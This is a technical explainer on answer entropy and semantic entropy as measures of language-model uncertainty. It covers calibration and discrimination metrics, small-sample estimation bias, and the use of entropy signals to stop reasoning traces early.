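# Answer Entropy as a Measure of Language Model Uncertainty, and Its Use to Stop Reasoning Early

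## Entropy, confidence and calibration: what the reader needs first

Answer entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. Over ten attempts, the entropy is zero if all the answers agree and high if they all differ. Researchers use it to estimate how uncertain a model is. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and their operators use answer entropy and similar signals to stop the reasoning early and save computation. Stopping early on this basis assumes that a model is probably right when its answers agree.

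### From one question to many answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. In greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same question should produce the same answer each time. In sampling, it draws the token at random according to the probabilities, so repeated runs can produce different answers.

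Two settings commonly control how tokens are drawn. A temperature below 1 sharpens the token probabilities, and one above 1 flattens them. Top-p limits the draw to the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) followed the developers' recommendations and sampled one model at temperature 1.0 and two others at 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95. The spread of answers depends on both the model and its settings, so comparing models sampled at different temperatures requires some care.

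A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, the text in which it works towards its answer, and only then states the answer. One token that falls differently near the start can send the trace along another route, which may end in the same place or somewhere else. The probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* adds up over all the traces *r* that could lead to it:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

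These probabilities, one for each different final answer, make up the answer distribution. Summing over every possible trace is infeasible, so researchers estimate the distribution by sampling traces, merging answers that differ only in how they are written ("1/2" and "0.5"), and counting how many traces end in each answer. If nine traces out of ten end in 109, the estimated probability of 109 is 0.9. Free-text answers must be merged by meaning, and the resulting entropy is called semantic entropy.

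A model also has an answer distribution partway through a trace. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, cut a trace after a chosen number of tokens, close the reasoning themselves and request the final answer. Such a request is a probe, and it returns a provisional answer. In one of their examples Qwen3-32B, an open model, had to work out Allen's age in ten years, given that Darrell's and Allen's ages stand in the ratio 7:11 and now total 162. The correct answer is 109. The full trace ran to 1,060 tokens, and greedy probes along the way returned these answers:

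| Reasoning tokens so far | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Allen is 99 today, so the first two answers are what one gets by leaving out the ten years.

### Entropy in bits

The formula comes from communication engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, wanted a number for how uncertain an outcome is when one knows only the probabilities. The number should vary continuously with the probabilities, and it should grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. It should also come out the same when a single choice is broken into two successive ones, with the second weighted by how often it arises. Up to a choice of unit, only one quantity meets all these conditions:

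$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If ten sampled answers split nine to one, the common answer contributes 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.137 and the rare one 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.332, for a total of 0.47 bits. An even split between two answers gives exactly 1 bit. Ten different answers give log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten samples. Entropy is zero only when a single answer has all the probability. Some papers use natural logarithms, which give 0.33 nats for the nine-to-one split, so a reader needs to know which base a paper uses before copying its threshold.

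Confidence, the probability of the most likely answer, is closely related to entropy, but entropy can change while confidence stays the same. For example, if two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If one answer has a probability of 0.6 and four others have 0.1 each, the entropy is 1.77 bits, but the confidence is still 0.6.

Entropy doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Suppose the correct answer is 109. If nine samples return 109 and one returns 99, the entropy is 0.47 bits. It is also 0.47 bits if nine return 99 and one returns 109, although the model now puts 90% on a wrong answer. This didn't matter for Shannon's purposes, since the meaning of a message was "irrelevant to the engineering problem", but it matters a great deal for language models. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, point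 out that entropy is a property of the model's own distribution, whereas correctness depends on a set of valid answers outside the model, and that there is no a priori reason for the two to correspond. They also find that much of the work relying on this link either assumes it or doesn't justify it.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were training models to lower their entropy well before reasoning models existed. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio studied how to train a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their objective rewards the classifier for fitting the labels and subtracts λ times the average entropy of its predictions on the unlabelled data. This pushes the classifier towards confident predictions on the unlabelled examples. It helps when the classes overlap little, because a boundary that leaves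 few uncertain predictions then probably runs through the gap between the classes.

On artificial data with two well-defined clusters, the method had an average error of 14.1%, against 14.9% for the same classifier trained on the labelled examples alone. Grandvalet and Bengio then changed the labels so that the true boundary cut through the middle of each cluster, where confident predictions on the unlabelled data are no guide to the correct label. The method did no harm there, because they chose λ by cross-validation on labelled examples, which set it close to zero. A system that lowers entropy, or relies on it, without labelled data to check against lacks this protection.

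The other precursor is majority voting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 reasoning paths for each question and returned the most common final answer, a method they named self-consistency. With Google's PaLM-540B, accuracy on the grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct reasoning paths tend to reach the same answer even when they differ, while mistaken paths tend to reach different answers. This is plausible for arithmetic slips, but less so when many samples misread the question in the same way.

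Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the majority was highly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K, and proposed low agreement as a sign of low confidence. Agreement seems to have carried information that the model's probabilities for whole outputs did not. Adjusted for length, those probabilities were nearly the same across outputs, and weighting the votes by them gave 74.1% accuracy, no better than a plain count. Self-consistency samples forty traces per question to improve accuracy, while early stopping uses the same signal with the aim of generating less than one full trace.

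### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination, and it can do well on one and fail the other. Calibration is how closely the stated probability matches how often the answers are correct. In the standard example, from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. Discrimination is how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values.

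Here are five invented answers, three of them correct, with two different scores.

| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| 4 | no | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 5 | no | 0.60 | 0.95 |

Score A is perfectly calibrated, because it gives every answer 60% and 60% of the answers are correct, but it can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Score B ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, but its average is 97%, far above the 60% of answers that are correct.

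Three measures recur in the literature:

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the size of the bin.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.
- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half.

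*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as a bet. If you draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence, AUROC is how often you win.

| Measure | Score A | Score B | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (ten equal bins) | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

ECE and the Brier score both rate A above B, even though A does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) warns about this problem with ECE, since a model that always reports its average accuracy can look well calibrated while providing no information about which answers will fail. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Using a hundred bins instead of ten raises B's ECE from 0.37 to 0.39 for the same answers.

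Researchers disagree somewhat about which property matters more. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) regard AUROC as the less useful of the two for deployment, because it does not measure whether confidence matches accuracy. Del and colleagues still chose AUROC. One of their signals was the model's stated confidence, which is often badly scaled. The other was agreement among samples, which moves in coarse steps (with two samples it can only be 0.5 or 1).

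Discrimination seems to matter most for a stopping rule. A cut-off between 0.96 and 0.97 on score B accepts the three correct answers and rejects the two wrong ones, while no cut-off on score A helps. But the operator has to find that cut-off using questions with known answers. An operator who skipped this step and read 0.96 as a 96% chance of being right would accept all five answers.

Real scores fall well short of B's ranking. Across the three reasoning models that Del and colleagues tested, agreement among samples had an average AUROC of 0.71 on mathematics with two samples, 0.76 with five and 0.79 with eight. At 0.79, using agreement to pick the correct answer from a random pair of one correct and one wrong still fails about one time in five, even with eight full traces per question.

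Calibration varies with how developers trained the model. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated over the meanings of their sampled answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that the later training used to turn a base model into an assistant tends to damage calibration even where it improves accuracy. They also found no calibration results in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a builder can seldom look up a model's calibration.

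### Why anyone wants to stop early

Each token in a reasoning trace costs the model's operator money and makes the user wait longer. When Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in a serving engine, mean response time fell in proportion to the drop in tokens generated.

Models also generate much of the trace after the answer has stopped changing. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, requested an answer after each successive part of a trace and looked for the earliest point after which it no longer changed. Models often reached that point well before they finished. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that, across five models, 41–52% of reasoning tokens came after the model first reached its final answer. Both papers measure when a model reaches its final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

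*Settle* (2026) looked at correct answers instead. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 87.8% of traces reached a correct answer early and kept it at every later check. The median trace among these did so about a fifth of the way through. Stopping each trace at that point would have cut the average length from 4,151 tokens to 1,704 and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%. No real system could do this, because choosing the point requires knowing the correct answer and everything the model wrote afterwards. Much of the accuracy gain probably also comes from traces that hit the token limit before finishing. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, accuracy without early stopping was already 94.0%, and stopping at the ideal point added only 1.4 points. It still cut the average length by more than half, from 4,809 tokens to 2,065.

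Some reasoning traces get worse as they go on. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes verbose overthinking, where the model reaches a correct answer and the remaining text doesn't change it, from harmful overthinking, where the model reaches a correct answer but ends on a wrong one. Stopping at the correct answer saves tokens in the first case and prevents a wrong final answer in the second.

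A deployed system can measure whether a model's answers agree, but not whether they are correct. It therefore infers from low entropy that the answer is correct, and from this that the model may stop. The first inference is a statistical claim about a particular model on particular questions, and it can fail wherever the model repeats the same mistake. The second depends on how the rest of the trace would have gone. Stopping on a wrong answer doesn't reduce accuracy if the full trace would also have ended wrong, but it does if the model would have corrected itself. In the problem about Allen's age, the probes at 0 and 128 tokens both returned 99. A rule that stops after two matching answers would have stopped there, 384 tokens before the first probe that returned the correct answer, 109.

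## Measuring how far a model's answers spread

Developers can estimate a model's answer distribution by sampling several complete answers, grouping free-text ones by meaning, and counting how often each answer appears. This takes too much compute for a system designed to stop a single trace early. Such a system can instead insert a probe into the trace and read the probabilities the model assigns to a list of candidate answers.

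| Procedure | Cost per question | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Sample answers and count them | One full trace per sample | Answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters |
| Sample answers, group them by meaning, then count | One full trace per sample, plus comparisons between answers | A second model that judges whether two answers mean the same |
| Probe and read probabilities | A few tokens per probe | Access to token probabilities, and a list of candidates |

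### Counting sampled answers

1. Send the model the same question *n* times with the same prompt and settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Extract the final answer from each output.
3. Convert the answers to a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same answer match.
4. Divide each answer's count by *n* and put the shares into Shannon's formula.

For multiple-choice questions, the option letter is enough to identify each answer, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) computes answer entropy from the letters. The procedure works with any model that returns text, including commercial models that don't expose their probabilities. But ten samples of a 4,000-token trace use 40,000 tokens, so an operator who wants to save tokens will mostly run the procedure on a test set, to check a signal that needs fewer tokens.

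Some outputs contain no answer, usually because the trace hit its token limit. If six of ten samples return 109 and four run out of tokens, dropping those four gives an entropy of zero, while counting "no answer" as an answer gives 0.97 bits. Either choice is acceptable, but a threshold set under one won't work under the other.

### Grouping free text by meaning

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which counts differently worded answers as one answer if they mean the same thing. In the paper's example, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Treated as three separate answers, these have an entropy of 1.36 bits. Merging the two that mean the same thing gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the entropy to 0.47 bits.

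Two answers count as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question, a test called mutual entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The question is needed because an answer such as "Paris" is not a statement by itself and so entails nothing.

1. Sample *n* answers and put the first in a group of its own.
2. Compare each later answer with one member of every existing group. Attach the question to both answers and ask an entailment model about each direction.
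3. If both directions come back as entailment, add the answer to that group. If no group matches, start a new one.
4. Add up the probability in each group and compute the entropy.

There are two ways to do the last step. If token probabilities are available, one multiplies them to get the probability of each answer, adds these up within each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Implementations often adjust for length, since long answers otherwise get tiny probabilities. If token probabilities are not available, one uses the share of samples in each group, which gives discrete semantic entropy. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the two methods produce nearly identical distributions on average, so a builder without token probabilities probably loses little.

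Grouping ten answers means comparing at most 45 pairs, and usually fewer, because each answer is compared with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues considered this a small amount of computation compared with generating the answers, because their entailment model was much smaller than the model under study. They also labelled 300 generations by hand and found the entailment model 92.7% accurate on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

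### The 2024 study and later changes

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. They set out to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with the random seed. They drew 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (elementary word problems). They left out the background passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

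Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in a sentence. The researchers took ten samples at temperature 1 to compute the entropy. They took one more at temperature 0.1 as the model's best answer, and GPT-4 compared this one with the reference. The test was whether the spread of the ten samples predicted an error in the eleventh. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the results were:

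| Score | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and rates whether its main answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | A classifier trained on the model's internal activations predicts correctness | 0.687 |

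Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, and the discrete version did about as well. Semantic entropy scored 0.10 higher than naive entropy, which is good evidence that merging answers by meaning helps. The absolute scores are less useful today because the models are old and answered in one sentence, without long reasoning traces. The test also included errors that a model makes consistently, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that semantic entropy is not suited to these.

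They extended the method to paragraphs using 21 biographies written by GPT-4, which they broke into 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. Resampling a sentence didn't work, since the new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their profession. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, sampled three short answers to each question, and averaged the entropy over the questions. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The hardest step was writing questions that targeted the claim, and most of the errors came from that step.

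Longer answers also cause trouble within a single sentence. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, found that the number of groups rises with answer length, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD. Once each of ten answers sits in its own group, discrete semantic entropy is 3.32 bits, whether the answers are near-paraphrases or have nothing in common. Their alternative drops the groups and compares every pair:

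$$S_i = \sum_j e^{f(a_i,\,a_j)/\tau}, \qquad \text{SNNE} = -\frac{\log S_1 + \log S_2 + \dots + \log S_n}{n}$$

Here *f* is the similarity of two answers and τ sets how sharply the score favours close matches. An answer with many near neighbours has a large sum *S*ᵢ, which lowers the score. This measure beat semantic entropy on average across five question-answering datasets for both models tested. However, it is not in bits and depends heavily on *f*. The main version measures shared wording, so it would rate "The answer is 109" and "The answer is 119" as similar because they differ by only one word. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical answers would need a different similarity function.

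McCabe and colleagues estimate how many different meanings the model could produce, including ones the sample has missed. The method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet caught. If *n* samples contain *k* meanings, and *f*₁ of these appear only once, the simplest estimate of the total is *kn*/(*n* − *f*₁). For example, if ten answers contain four meanings that appear 6, 2, 1 and 1 times, the estimate is 4 × 10/8 = 5, so one meaning is probably missing.

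In a comparison of eleven methods for flagging wrong answers, two refined estimates of the number of distinct meanings ranked above semantic entropy. Kuhn and colleagues had already found that the plain count helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, ten samples contained 1.89 meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. The count alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy.

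### Reading the probabilities at a probe

1. Pause the trace and append a short request for the answer, whose wording can itself affect the result.
2. Read the probability the model gives to each candidate on the list.
3. Divide by the total over the list, so that the probabilities add up to 1, and compute the entropy.
4. Delete the request and let the trace continue, or stop it there.

Laaouach's *HALT-CoT* scores candidates this way after each reasoning step, using the model's next-token scores. This is simple when each candidate is a single token, such as an option letter or "yes". If the tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 109 and 112 begin with the same token, so telling them apart requires multiplying the probabilities of each candidate's tokens.

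Repeated sampling measures the spread of answers across all the traces a model might write, whereas a probe measures the spread given only the one trace written so far. Suppose half of a model's traces end in 109 and half in 99. Sampling complete answers gives an entropy of about 1 bit, but a probe near the end of any one trace gives close to zero, because the trace has already reached an answer. Low entropy late in a trace may therefore show only that the model is about to repeat what it has just written. Sampling several continuations from the point of the probe would recover the missing spread, but each continuation uses tokens that the operator was trying to save.

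### Token entropy

Many papers use "entropy" for a different quantity. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token *v* at position *t*:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log_2 p_t(v)$$

Token entropy has one value for every position in the output, and it includes choices of wording. If a model always answers Paris but is equally likely to begin with "Paris" or "It's", its token entropy at the first position is 1 bit and its answer entropy is zero.

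Average token entropy can also be low when answer entropy is high. Suppose a 1,000-token trace has one early fork between two equally likely methods, one leading to 109 and the other to 99, and every other token is certain. The answer entropy is 1 bit, but the average token entropy is 0.001 bits. *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that high token entropy often marks the points where a reasoning trace could go several ways, and that averaging over a long trace hides them.

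Unlike a comparison of whole outputs, token entropy needs only one output and shows where in it the uncertainty lies. *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) uses it on models that turn written instructions into network configurations. High entropy on parameter values suggests that the instruction left a value unspecified, while high entropy on keywords suggests uncertainty about the task or the syntax.

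Token entropy can also predict errors fairly well, depending on how it is summarized. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) tested Phi-3.5-Mini on 500 mathematics problems at four temperatures, and the best summaries, which were running totals and low quantiles, had AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.84. A running total grows with the length of the output, so it may predict errors partly because hard problems get longer answers. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that token confidence could in principle catch errors that answer entropy can't, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time and still assign low probability to its own tokens.

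Answer entropy is a more direct measure than token entropy of whether a model has settled on an answer. Token entropy makes sense when the budget allows only one output, or when it matters where in the output the model is uncertain.

### What a few samples miss

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.2. The true entropy is 0.72 bits, but there is a 33% chance (0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵) that five samples all agree. When they do, the measured entropy is zero, which wrongly suggests that the model always gives the same answer.

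The error also has a direction. Counting underestimates entropy on average, mainly because rare answers often fail to turn up. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) derives the size of the shortfall, which for *K* possible answers and *n* samples is approximately (*K* − 1)/2*n* in nats. The standard remedy, the Miller–Madow correction, adds this amount back. Since *K* is unknown, the formula in *Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) uses *m*, the number of different answers in the sample. In bits:

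$$\hat H_{\text{MM}} = \hat H + \frac{m-1}{2n \ln 2}$$

For the 80–20 split, exact calculation gives these results:

| Samples | Chance that all agree | Average entropy from counting | Average after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 0.55 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 10 | 11% | 0.64 bits | 0.70 bits |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.68 bits | 0.72 bits |

With twenty samples, the correction brings the average estimate close to the true entropy. But when all the samples agree, *m* is 1, so the added term is zero and the corrected entropy is still zero. A stopping rule would act in exactly this case. More elaborate estimators can have the same problem. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) proposes one designed for small samples, and it reduces to the plain count when only one answer appears. The paper also notes that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general.

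When every sample agrees, it is more informative to calculate which probabilities for the answer the agreement rules out. An answer with probability *p* appears in all *n* samples with probability *pⁿ*. Five matching samples would still occur 5% of the time if the answer's true probability were only 0.55. The same is true of ten samples at 0.74 and twenty at 0.86. Five matching samples are therefore too few to show that the model puts at least 90% probability on one answer.

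The correction also fails when there are many possible answers. With fifty equally likely answers, the true entropy is 5.64 bits, but ten samples can show at most 3.32 bits, and the correction adds at most 0.65. According to *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, the correction assumes a sample large enough to contain each outcome many times. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that the plain estimate is reliable only when there are far more samples than possible answers, and that the correction doesn't remove this requirement. *A Comparative Analysis of Discrete Entropy Estimators for Large-Alphabet Problems*, which reviews 21 estimators, finds that simple corrections help when there are slightly too few samples but leave a large bias when there are far too few.

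The shortage also occurs with language models. McCabe and colleagues compared entropies from ten samples with entropies from a hundred for five models. On BioASQ, the mean squared error of the plain count ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models. Adjusting for the estimated number of unseen meanings reduced the error to between 0.69 and 0.83.

Better estimates of entropy don't necessarily make much better error detectors. When McCabe and Huang used entropy to flag wrong answers, five corrected estimators all beat the plain count, but their AUROCs differed from one another by less than 0.001. This is plausible because AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the questions, and a correction that raises most scores together barely changes the ranking. Such a correction does, however, change which questions fall below a fixed threshold.

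### Choices that change the number

Sampling temperature changes the entropy of a model's answers even though the model stays the same. The effect is easy to calculate when the answer is a single token. An 80–20 split between two answers at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.72 bits. At temperature 0.5, the split becomes 94–6 and the entropy falls to 0.32 bits. At temperature 2, the split becomes 67–33 and the entropy rises to 0.92 bits. In a long trace, temperature acts on every token, so its effect on the final answers is hard to predict and has to be measured.

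Researchers don't agree on the best sampling temperature. Kuhn and colleagues got the highest AUROC at 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones too many mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues tested a newer model with their own pairwise score and found 0.5 too low and 2.0 too high. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and reported that the details of sampling made little difference. A builder should probably tune the temperature for each model and then keep it fixed.

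**Number of samples.** The maximum entropy for *n* samples is log₂ *n*, or 2.32 bits for five samples and 3.32 for ten. *Evaluating Escalation Signals* divides by this maximum so that results from different sample sizes can be compared. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but it still depends on *n* when a model has only a few plausible answers. For example, a four-to-one split gives 0.31 with five samples and 0.22 with ten. Fixing *n* in advance avoids this problem.

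Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough, and Nguyen and colleagues saw little improvement beyond about ten at low temperatures. Both judged how well a score ranks answers, which requires fewer samples than estimating the entropy accurately in bits.

A probe can't detect an answer that isn't on its list of candidate answers. In the problem about Allen's age, the model's provisional answers included 112 and 119, and a list containing only 99 and 109 would have missed both. Rescaling the listed answers' probabilities to sum to 1 then hides the omission. Suppose the model gives 0.30 to 109, 0.05 to 99 and 0.65 to numbers that aren't listed. After rescaling, 109 has a probability of 0.86 and the entropy is 0.59 bits. Counting everything unlisted as one further answer gives 1.14 bits, and the true entropy is higher still if the 0.65 is spread over several numbers.

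The simplest safeguard is to record the total before rescaling, here 0.35, and to distrust the entropy when that total is low. For numerical questions, Laaouach's software builds lists from the answers in the training data plus a range of integers, which can still leave out fractions, expressions and unusually large numbers. Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions don't have this problem.

The right way to group sampled answers depends on what the question asks for. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a broadcaster launched its digital service. Some sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998, and the procedure put them in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain. Entropy can also be high because a question has several correct answers. For example, a model asked to name a continent could correctly name a different one each time.

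Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* that this comparison step is the method's weak point. The entailment models they tested gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. General-purpose text encoders made the opposite mistake, giving 0.91 to pairs of answers that contradicted each other on the key fact.

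Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to judge whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Using it in place of the earlier comparison method raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.61 to 0.73 over 18 combinations of model and dataset, some involving images, and cut the comparison time from about 1.2 seconds per question to 0.03. The initial 0.61 is far below the 0.79 in the *Nature* study by Farquhar and colleagues, which used different models and datasets and grouped answers mostly with GPT-3.5. The published AUROC of semantic entropy is therefore a poor guide to what a new system will achieve.

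Automatic grouping can separate answers even when they all mean the same thing. McCabe and colleagues compared automatic grouping with one person's grouping of the answers to 131 questions. Where the person had put all the answers to a question in one group, an entailment model put 89% of pairs together and GPT-4o-mini 80%. Wrongly separating one answer out of ten splits 9 of the 45 pairs (20%) and raises the entropy from zero to 0.47 bits. These mistakes push the estimate up, while small samples push it down. The two errors can cancel on average and still leave the estimates for individual questions badly wrong, so some of the groups are worth checking by hand.

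## Testing whether low entropy means a correct answer

Low entropy is useful to a builder only if the model's answers are right more often when entropy is low. A builder can check this with a few hundred questions that have known answers and come from the same kind of work the system will do.

### The basic test

1. Decide which answer to mark. If the system will return the majority answer, mark that one. If it will return the answer from a single trace, mark that instead.
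2. Sample each question *n* times, compute the entropy, and record whether the marked answer is correct.
3. Sort the questions into bins by entropy. Five samples can produce only seven different values, so each value can have its own bin.
4. Compute the accuracy in each bin.
5. Report discrimination and calibration as separate numbers.

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *When Models Hesitate*. They gave 130 prompts to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Fifty prompts were GSM8K word problems, fifty were multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a test covering 57 subjects), and thirty were instructions with a formal constraint, such as listing three colours as a JSON array. The researchers took five samples per prompt at temperature 0.7 and graded the majority answer, which gave 520 results.

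| Split of the five samples | Results | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree (0 bits) | 421 | 40 | 90.5% |
| Four to one (0.72 bits) | about 69 | about 37 | about 45% |
| More divided (0.97 bits or more) | about 30 | about 24 | about 20% |

Arana and colleagues report the first row and an error rate of 61.6% for the other 99 results combined. The split of those 99 into two rows is an approximation based on the accuracies they report at different thresholds.

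Low entropy is clearly associated with correct answers here. Even checking only whether all five samples agree gives an AUROC of 0.76 on these counts. But 40 of the 101 errors have zero entropy, so no entropy threshold can separate them from the 381 correct answers that also have zero entropy.

The AUROC ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By type of task, it was 0.66 on multiple-choice questions, 0.68 on word problems and 0.96 on the constraint prompts. For the constraint prompts, software checked whether each sample met the constraint, and the researchers computed the entropy of the passes and failures. The 0.96 is less impressive than it looks, because a system that can run such a check doesn't need entropy to find the failures.

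### Turning bits into a probability

Calibration compares a stated probability with an observed frequency. Entropy is not a probability, and an entropy of 0.72 bits does not imply any particular accuracy, so we can test its calibration only after converting it into a probability of being correct.

One option is to use confidence, the share of samples that give the most common answer. By this measure, the models in the table were overconfident. Accuracy was 90.5% when all five samples agreed (100% confidence) and about 45% when four agreed (80% confidence). Confidence also has a minimum that depends on the task. On a question with four options, at least a quarter of the samples will give the most common answer, even if the model is guessing.

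The other option is to learn the conversion from labelled questions. The simplest version assigns each new question the accuracy of its bin, so an answer with zero entropy would get a 90.5% chance of being right. The builder needs a second set of labelled questions to check these probabilities, because they fit the first set by construction. If accuracy falls steadily as entropy rises, the conversion corrects the probabilities but leaves the ranking of the questions unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same and right answers are no easier to tell from wrong ones. The conversion applies only to the model, settings and kind of question used to fit it.

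Papers use "calibrated" in other senses, which can mislead a builder looking for a ready-made probability. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, use "calibration quality" to mean AUROC. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, propose a Calibrated Entropy Score, which compares an output's token entropies with those of outputs already judged correct. A score of 0.8 means that the entropies are high by that standard, not that the output has an 80% chance of being wrong.

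### Comparing entropy with surprisal

There is also a direct check in bits. The surprisal of an answer is −log₂ of the probability the model gives it, so unlikely answers have high surprisal. Entropy is the average surprisal of answers drawn from the model's own distribution.

Take a group of questions on which the model gives probability *p*₁ to its first choice, *p*₂ to its second, and so on. Suppose the first choice is correct on a share *r*₁ of these questions, the second on a share *r*₂, and so on. The entropy and the mean surprisal of the true answer are then:

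$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i \qquad\qquad S = -\sum_i r_i \log_2 p_i$$

If the answer distribution is calibrated, each *r*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ, and the two formulas are identical. The same holds for every other group of questions, so the mean entropy over a whole test set should equal the mean surprisal of the true answer.

For example, suppose a model assigns 90% probability to one answer and 10% to another, and one of the two is always correct. The entropy of this distribution is 0.47 bits. The top answer has a surprisal of 0.152 bits, and the other has a surprisal of 3.322 bits.

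- If the top answer is right 90% of the time, the mean surprisal is also 0.47 bits.
- If it is right only 70% of the time, the mean surprisal is 0.7 × 0.152 + 0.3 × 3.322 = 1.10 bits.

In the second case, the mean surprisal exceeds the entropy by 0.63 bits, so the model is overconfident. It would be underconfident if the mean surprisal were below the entropy.

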